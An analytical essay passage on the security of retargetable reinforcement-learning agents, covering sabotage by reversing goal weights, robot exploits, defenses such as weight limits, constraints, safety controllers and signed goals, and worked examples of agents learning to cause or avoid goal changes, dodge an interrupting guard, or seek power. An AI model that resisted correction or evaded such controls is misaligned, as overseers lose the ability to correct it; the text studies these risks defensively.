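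The GPI guarantee also applies to the reversed goal, so an attacker can exploit it without training anything. The agent earns at least as much under −w as any stored policy, so it earns at most as much under w as the worst of them. In the five-state world, as shown earlier, an agent with only the food and water policies responds to w = (−1, −1) by walking between S and M forever. Under the original goal (1, 1), this earns 0, the lowest possible return, while either stored policy would have earned 1 from S.

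Features that exist for safety can also help an attacker. Suppose the second feature records collisions with people instead of water, and the library contains only the food policy, which never enters B. To avoid B, the agent had to learn that entering it gives (0, 1). An attacker who sets w = (0, 1) therefore sends the agent into B. If the collision lay several steps off the food policy's path, the agent would have no route to follow, as with distant food in the earlier example. A behavioral foundation model would have a route if its training covered seeking as well as avoiding.

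Exact reversal requires the successor features of fixed policies. An agent that stores only the optimal action values for each task, as in Q-averaging, cannot get the optimal values of the reversed task by changing their sign, because a different policy is optimal for that task.

### Three kinds of access

An authorized user may have a harmful goal. For example, a delivery robot's operator could tell it to block a fire exit, and requiring a password would not prevent this because the operator has one.

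An intruder may gain the ability to write w. Changing only w leaves the network's parameters untouched, so checking that the model file is intact would not reveal the change.

Finally, the developer may release the model weights (the network's learned parameters), or someone may steal them. Anyone who has the weights can bypass input checks by running the network without the software that contains them. A released copy of a behavioral foundation model also includes everything needed to give it a new goal.

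### What the record contains

*Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known case of a reversed objective. The researchers used software that designs molecules and normally penalizes predicted toxicity. When they rewarded toxicity instead, the software generated thousands of candidates within hours, including known chemical weapons. They did not make any of them. The case is good evidence that a small edit can turn a safety objective into a harmful one. However, the software had no successor features and searched afresh under the new score, so the case provides no evidence about how well a retargeted agent would act.

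IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of two four-legged robots and two humanoids made by Unitree. The flaw gave attackers complete control of a robot, and an infected robot could infect others within range. The firmware still had the underlying weaknesses in September 2025. IEEE Spectrum knew of no earlier major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. One of the two humanoids was the G1, the model on which Li and colleagues ran BFM-Zero.

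Later reports suggest that the problem went beyond a single mistake. The survey *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) found serious flaws that affect Unitree's whole fleet, and notes that the G1 shares its firmware design, Bluetooth setup and cloud service with the company's four-legged robots. *CVE-2026-1442*, an entry in NVD, the US government's catalog of security flaws, describes a flaw that could let an unauthorized user alter firmware updates that the robots would then trust. It appeared to affect all Unitree products as of February 2026. In August, The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported two more ways to take full control of a version of the G1, and nobody had yet verified which firmware fixed them.

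None of these reports involves a change to a weight vector, and no misuse of a successor-feature agent or a behavioral foundation model has been publicly documented. This is only mildly reassuring, because few such agents seem to have been used outside the laboratory.

It is also unclear how much retargetability adds to an attacker's options, though with a language model it probably adds little. Anyone can ask for a different objective in the prompt, and anyone who has the model's parameters can fine-tune it (train it further on new examples). Shi and colleagues' negative weights make some harmful blends easier to produce, but an attacker already had other ways to get similar behavior.

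The difference is probably larger with robots. An intruder with full control of a robot can already replace its software, but making a humanoid walk to a chosen place and do something there requires a good controller. Training one can take days, while a pretrained model such as Meta Motivo responds to a new reward in seconds. Retargeting would save an attacker that training and much of the expertise. It would not give the robot skills it never learned or let the attacker express goals outside the feature span.

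Robots without a goal input can also be attacked. DeGeurin (2026), in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers*, reports that computer scientists planted a hidden trigger in an AI model that controls a robot, so that a secret code word set off dangerous behavior. That attack requires someone to tamper with the model first, whereas an attacker can change a retargetable agent's behavior just by gaining access to its goal input.

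### Allowed ranges for the weights

The simplest limit is to restrict which vectors the agent accepts. If both weights must be at least zero, the agent rejects (−1, −1), which prevents the sabotage described above.

The same rule blocks an overseer's reasonable request that the agent avoid B, which requires a vector such as (0, −1). With nonnegative weights, entering B is never worth less than staying in the corridor, so no permitted vector gives the agent a reason to stay out. The overseer can use (1, 0), which sends the agent to A while A is open. But if somebody blocks the doors to A and C and the agent relearns its successor features, B and the corridor are both worth zero under (1, 0), and the agent may enter B.

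A designer can make the request possible again by replacing the water feature with its negative. A positive weight on "minus water" makes the agent avoid B, but then nobody can ask it to find water. Using both versions would restore every goal, including the sabotage. The designer therefore has to decide, for each feature, which direction nobody will ever legitimately need. This is easy for collisions but hard for water, since people may have good reason to seek it or to avoid it.

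Cannon, Gresavage and colleagues (2024), in *Stacked Universal Successor Feature Approximators for Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, built their features this way for a simulated spacecraft. The features count crashing, using fuel and taking time as negative amounts, and the adjustable weights lie between 0 and 1, so no allowed setting rewards a crash. But if a user could set the crash weight to 0, the agent would become indifferent to crashing, so the lower limit for such a weight should be above zero.

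Limiting each weight to a range is of little use when the features are learned, because a single weight has no fixed meaning. The overseer can instead keep a list of recorded dangerous moves and reject any w that gives one of them a positive reward, φ · w. This check covers only the listed moves and the reward for making them, so it would miss a goal that leads the agent through danger on the way to something harmless.

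No rule about a goal's weights can be used to determine a person's purpose, because "fetch the package" has the same weights whether or not the user owns the package.

### Penalties that users cannot change

An overseer can also lock some weights and let users set the rest. Suppose room C contains fragile equipment. A third feature equals 1 when the agent enters C, and the overseer locks that feature's weight at −1. The library has policies for A, B and C. With user weights of (½, ½), entering C is worth 0.75 − 1 = −0.25, so the agent enters A or B.

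A user can outweigh the penalty by raising the other two weights. With those weights at (3, 3), A is worth 3 and the trip to C is worth 0.9 × (4.5 − 1) = 3.15, so the agent goes to C and breaks the equipment. Locking the penalty therefore also requires a cap on the weights that users control. If neither can exceed 1, the agent stays out of C.

Because the overseer sets the penalty in advance, it will sometimes be wrong. If C catches fire and the equipment no longer matters, users still cannot send the agent there. Someone must be able to change the penalty, and that person has power over the users.

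In 2026 a US court treated a developer's power of this kind as a security risk. The Pentagon had labeled Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after a dispute over the possible use of its products for mass surveillance and autonomous armed drones. On September 25 an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the label. According to Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, the majority wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from performing functions that the Pentagon considered part of the contract. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records the court's finding that the Secretary had stayed within the limits of the statute and the Constitution.

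In a case about a different rule, a federal judge in California had already found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. On November 20, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full appeals court would probably rehear the Washington case, but the court had not yet decided.

The case involved a language model and a contract, not a weight vector, but the same conflict could arise over locked penalties. These protect other people from the user but leave the user dependent on whoever can unlock them. Requiring both parties to approve a change would reduce that dependence but slow urgent corrections.

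### Constraints and caution

A constraint cannot be outbid in the same way, because the program adjusts the price to the goal. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Constrained Policy Transfer with Successor Features*, give each task two weight vectors, w_r for reward and w_c for safety. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while its expected safety total stays at or above a threshold τ. It acts on the highest value, over all stored policies and actions, of

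ψᵢ(s, a) · w_r + λ ψᵢ(s, a) · w_c

where λ ≥ 0 is the price of safety in units of reward. Ordinary GPI gives no assurance that the new behavior will satisfy the constraint, even if every stored policy satisfied its own.

To find λ, the program starts at zero and picks the best stored policy at that price. If the policy breaks the constraint, λ rises, and the program picks again. (The paper's formula for this update contains the reward value where the derivation requires the safety value.) In the example with the fragile equipment, let the safety feature be −1 for entering C, and require an expected total of 0. The trip to C then misses the threshold by 0.9, so with a step size of 0.1 each round raises λ by 0.09:

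| User weights | Reward for A | Reward for C | Rounds needed | Final λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (½, ½) | 0.5 | 0.675 | 3 | 0.27 |
| (3, 3) | 3 | 4.05 | 13 | 1.17 |

In both cases the agent ends up in A or B, and in the second the penalty λ has risen above the locked penalty of 1 that failed before. The right λ also depends on where the agent is, so Feng and colleagues recompute it as the agent moves. In M, with weights of (3, 3), λ would have to exceed 1.8 to keep the agent out of C.

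They tested the method in a four-room grid with traps, on a simulated arm with unsafe regions and on a robot that had to reach a goal in a room with hazards. It generally had the fewest failures of the transfer methods. In the grid, it also had fewer failures than agents that ignored the penalty (λ = 0) or added it to the reward unweighted (λ = 1). Updating λ less often led to more failures, but still fewer than keeping it fixed. No method avoided all failures, because the agents were still learning and exploring during these tests.

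The guarantee holds only if some mixture of the stored policies satisfies the constraint, because otherwise no penalty is large enough to enforce it. The method also handles only a finite set of discrete actions, so the team had to divide continuous movements into steps. Finally, the constraint applies to an expected discounted total. If each failure counts as 1, a limit of 0.05 allows an average of one failure in 20 episodes, or more if the failures come late, because discounting makes them count less.

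The main benefit for access control is the second weight vector, which lets users change w_r while only the overseer can change w_c and τ. An intruder who can change all three can switch the constraint off.

Variance offers another way to make the agent careful. Gimelfarb, Sanner and colleagues (2021), in *Risk-Aware Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Successor Features*, score each action by approximately

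ψ(s, a) · w + (β / 2) wᵀ Σ(s, a) w

where Σ records how much the feature totals vary from one episode to another. A negative β makes the agent avoid uncertain returns. In the earlier example of the risky room, which holds two units of food half the time, the variance is 1. With w = (1, 0) and β = −0.2, the risky room is worth 0.9 and A is worth 1, so the agent chooses A.

The penalty is the same for w and −w, because w appears in it twice and the two minus signs cancel. Under (−1, 0), the risky room is worth −1.1 and A is worth −1. Aversion to variance therefore protects against bad luck but not against a reversed goal, and it makes the results more predictable for a saboteur who takes over the agent.

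Gimelfarb and colleagues also show that storing cautious policies is not enough to make an agent cautious. In a grid with traps, both stored policies were optimal for a risk-averse agent, but an agent that re-scored them by average return alone took a needlessly dangerous route. Over 128 tasks in the four-room grid, the risk-aware agent collected less reward than an agent using ordinary successor features, as expected. Its failures gradually declined, while the ordinary agent's rose slightly. On a simulated arm, the risk-aware agent had considerably fewer failures than the ordinary one on targets it had never trained on.

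Feng and colleagues also found that the variance-averse agent ignored harmless objects that gave a positive reward only 5% of the time. A constraint on unsafe events avoids this problem. The tension between safety and performance also arises outside retargeting. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) observe in *SB-TRPO* that existing methods for strict safety constraints can struggle to reach high safety without giving up a lot of task performance.

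### A separate safety controller

All the limits so far depend on the agent's own predictions, so they fail if its successor features are wrong. A separate controller can monitor the agent's actions and change the ones that would lead to an unsafe state. It does not need w as an input, so it works the same way whoever set the goal.

Cannon and colleagues studied this arrangement with a simulated spacecraft that inspects 100 points on another spacecraft and can see each point only when it is sunlit. The safety controller uses a model of the craft's motion to make the smallest change to the agent's actions that prevents it from crashing or breaking limits such as maximum speed. The agent receives a penalty of 0.01 for each step on which the controller is active. Most agents learned to inspect well, so the researchers focused on fuel use.

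The next table compares the successor-feature agent with a standard algorithm, soft actor-critic. "Adjustable" agents were trained with varying weights, and "fixed" agents were trained with one setting. The numbers summarize fuel use over all of training, scaled so that the agent that used the least fuel scores 0 and the one that used the most scores 1.

| Agent | Without the controller | With the controller |
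|---|---|---|
| Standard, fixed | 0.01 | 0.51 |
| Standard, adjustable | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| Successor features, fixed | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Successor features, adjustable | 0.01 | 0.04 |

Every agent used more fuel with the controller's protection than without it, slightly more for the successor-feature agents and far more for the standard ones. In the versions with fixed weights, average fuel use with the controller was 10.9 for successor features after 10 million steps, while the standard agent never got below 191.8. In a simpler task, landing a craft on the moon, the controller made little difference.

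The comparison favors successor features for a reason unrelated to goals, since their networks had about 9.4 million parameters, 26 times as many as the standard agent's. Cannon and colleagues did not test a standard agent of that size. The performance advantage was also unstable. Between 7.5 and 10 million steps, the adjustable successor-feature agent's average fuel use rose from 12.3 to 29.5, while its inspection reward fell from 1.97 to 1.77.

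The successor-feature agent used more fuel when the adjustable weights varied only between 0.4 and 0.6 in training than when they varied between 0 and 1. The standard agent used less fuel with the narrower range. An overseer who intends to allow only a narrow range may therefore still do better to train a successor-feature agent on a wide one.

This study did not test deliberate misuse of the goal. If the controller's model of the craft is right and its list of unsafe states is complete, a controller of this kind should prevent a crash even when someone chooses the goal vector to do harm. However, it cannot make the agent do useful work. In the five-state world, a controller could block entry to a dangerous room, but an agent with w = (−1, −1) would keep walking between S and M, breaking no safety rule and collecting nothing.

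### Authentication and logs

Authentication helps keep an intruder from setting the goal. The overseer signs each goal vector with a secret key, and the robot rejects any vector without a valid signature. The signature should also cover the time and the robot's identity, or an intruder could record a valid goal and send it again later or to a different robot.

*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025), an assessment of Unitree's G1, found a novel two-layer encryption system but also critical vulnerabilities, and concluded that such a robot could leak data or be used to attack other systems. Signatures offer no protection if an intruder controls the computer that checks them. The safety controller and the check on w are therefore safer on separate hardware that the main computer cannot rewrite.

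Logs help the overseer reconstruct an attack and deter users who know that the overseer can identify them, but they do not stop an attack. A useful entry records who set the goal, the vector, the reward function or examples behind it, and the states that the vector ranks highest. With an option keyboard, the log should also contain the goal given to the player, since the weights in use at a given moment can look like the opposite of that goal. The log must be copied off the machine promptly, because an intruder with full control could erase it.

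None of this restricts a person who has a copy of the model weights. The only defenses against such a person are limiting what the network can do, for example by leaving harmful behavior out of the training data or features, and not releasing the weights. Both also limit what legitimate users can do.

### Whether the agent would resist a change of goal

Another worry is that the agent itself might interfere with the goal input. Successor features with GPI give it no incentive to do so, because action values are computed as if the goal weights w will stay the same from now on. Making a later switch more or less likely therefore does not change an action's value.

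Suppose M contains a button that disconnects the goal input. The agent gains nothing by either pressing or avoiding it, so if the button lies on the shortest path to the goal, the agent will press it.

Training an agent across goal switches can give it an incentive to cause them. Suppose designers train an agent to maximize the sum of its rewards on episodes in which w changes partway through, with each reward calculated under the w in force at the time. The current goal is food, (1, 0), and passing through M switches it to (2, 0). Entering A at once earns 1. Going to M, returning to S and then entering A earns 0.81 × 2 = 1.62, so the agent learns to cause the switch.

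The agent can also have a reason to avoid a switch. If it is in M and returning to S would change the goal to (0.1, 0), going back and entering A would earn only 0.09. Entering C earns 0.75, so the agent takes the worse food to avoid the switch. The best route for food is the same under all three vectors. Rescaling a goal changes which goal such an agent prefers, even though it never changes the best policy for that goal.

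One remedy is to adjust the agent's reward at each switch, subtracting any value it gains and adding back any value it loses. Successor features make this adjustment easy to compute, since it is the difference between the current state's values under the old w and the new one. In the first case, M has a value of 0.9 before the switch and 1.8 after it. Subtracting 0.9 reduces the value of going there to 0.81, so the agent enters A. In the second case, S has a value of 1 under the old goal and 0.1 under the new one. Adding 0.9 makes the value of going back 0.9 × (0.1 + 0.9) = 0.9, as it was without a switch.

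Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) analyzed this idea, known as utility indifference, in *Corrigibility*. They call an agent corrigible if it cooperates with attempts to correct it. None of the proposals they studied met all of their requirements. For example, an indifferent agent has no reason to protect the switch from damage, so the button in M would still be at risk.

Whether training creates a motive depends on the details of the update rule. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) proved that, under certain conditions, Q-learning still learns the policy that would be best without interruptions, because its update uses the best next action instead of the one the agent actually took. Successor features have a similar property. Their update uses the action that the policy for a fixed goal would take next, even if someone changed the goal while the data was being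 recorded.

An agent can learn to avoid physical intervention if the interruptions are recorded as results of its own actions. Suppose a guard stops the agent at the door to A half the time and ends the episode. If this is recorded as an ordinary outcome of going to A, the successor features of that move fall from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0). When only food counts, the move is then worth 0.5, while an agent whose library includes the policy for C values the trip through M at 0.675. It therefore takes that trip and avoids the guard. Leaving out the interrupted moves, or recording them as the guard's actions, keeps the prediction for A at (1, 0).

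The same can happen with a safety controller that changes actions. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) showed that some standard algorithms ignore such changes and others learn to avoid them, so developers can influence the outcome by their choice of algorithm. The spacecraft agents had an explicit penalty for activating the controller. This encourages them to avoid unsafe states, which is harmless as long as they cannot disable the controller instead.

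### What the retargetability theorem covers

In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) proved that under reasonably broad conditions, most reward functions have optimal policies that avoid deactivation, and argued that an intelligent agent would therefore very probably resist correction. For example, if we add an "off" room with features (0, 0) to the five-state world, any goal with a positive weight on food or water makes A or B better than that room.

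Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, extended the argument to agents that are not optimal. They consider any procedure that takes a parameter θ, such as a reward function, and chooses between a set of outcomes X and another set Y. The theorem compares θ with its permutations, the parameters that contain the same numbers in a different order. It requires n permutations that meet three conditions whenever θ leads the procedure to favor X:

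1. Each permutation makes the procedure favor Y instead.
2. Each rearranged parameter is one that the procedure accepts.
3. No two rearrangements, even of different starting parameters, give the same result.

For any θ, at least n times as many of its permutations then favor Y as favor X. This follows by counting, because each parameter that favors X can be matched with n different parameters that favor Y, and no two parameters that favor X share a match.

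Turner and Tadepalli use the video game *Pac-Man* as an example, reduced to three outcomes: dying to a ghost, eating a cherry or eating an apple. If the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, death is best in two of the six possible arrangements and survival is best in the other four. When death is best, swapping its value with either fruit's makes survival best, so n is 2. They call surviving power-seeking because it keeps more of the agent's options open.

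The example closest to a weight vector is another game, *Montezuma's Revenge*, where the reward is a weighted sum of the items the agent holds at the end. The first room contains a key, and a sword lies a few rooms away. If an agent that can reach both stays in the first room, the key must have the larger weight, so swapping the two weights makes the agent leave. A weaker algorithm that never finds the way out is not retargetable in this sense, whatever the weights. Turner and Tadepalli therefore speculate that more capable algorithms are more retargetable.

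The conditions can fail for a small set of features. In the five-state world, the first condition fails even though M keeps more options open than A or B does. The only rearrangement of (1, 0) is (0, 1), which sends the agent to B instead of A, so no permutation leads to M. The theorem therefore makes no prediction about whether most goals send the agent to M. The overseer cannot permute the rewards of the three rooms freely, because C's reward always depends on those of A and B.

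Even where its conditions hold, the theorem only compares separate settings of w, each fixed before the agent acts, so it does not describe an agent whose overseer changes w at run time. An agent can therefore be easy to retarget without having an incentive to prevent retargeting. The theorem also counts all permutations equally, while an overseer picks goals for a reason. If an agent will only ever receive ten goals, only its behavior under those ten matters.

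Turner and Tadepalli also say that their results do not prove that anyone will build agents that seek power over the world, and that the results are not a concern if the agent's goals match human interests or its decisions are not retargetable. They do not see how to apply the theorem to environments that have infinitely many states and that the agent observes only in part. Most work for physical robots takes place in such environments.

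An overseer can look for the motive in a particular agent by comparing the value of each move in two versions of the same situation, one with a goal change pending and one without. For the agent that learned across switches, going to M for food is worth 1.62 with the change pending and 0.81 without it. For a GPI agent with fixed successor features, both values are 0.81.
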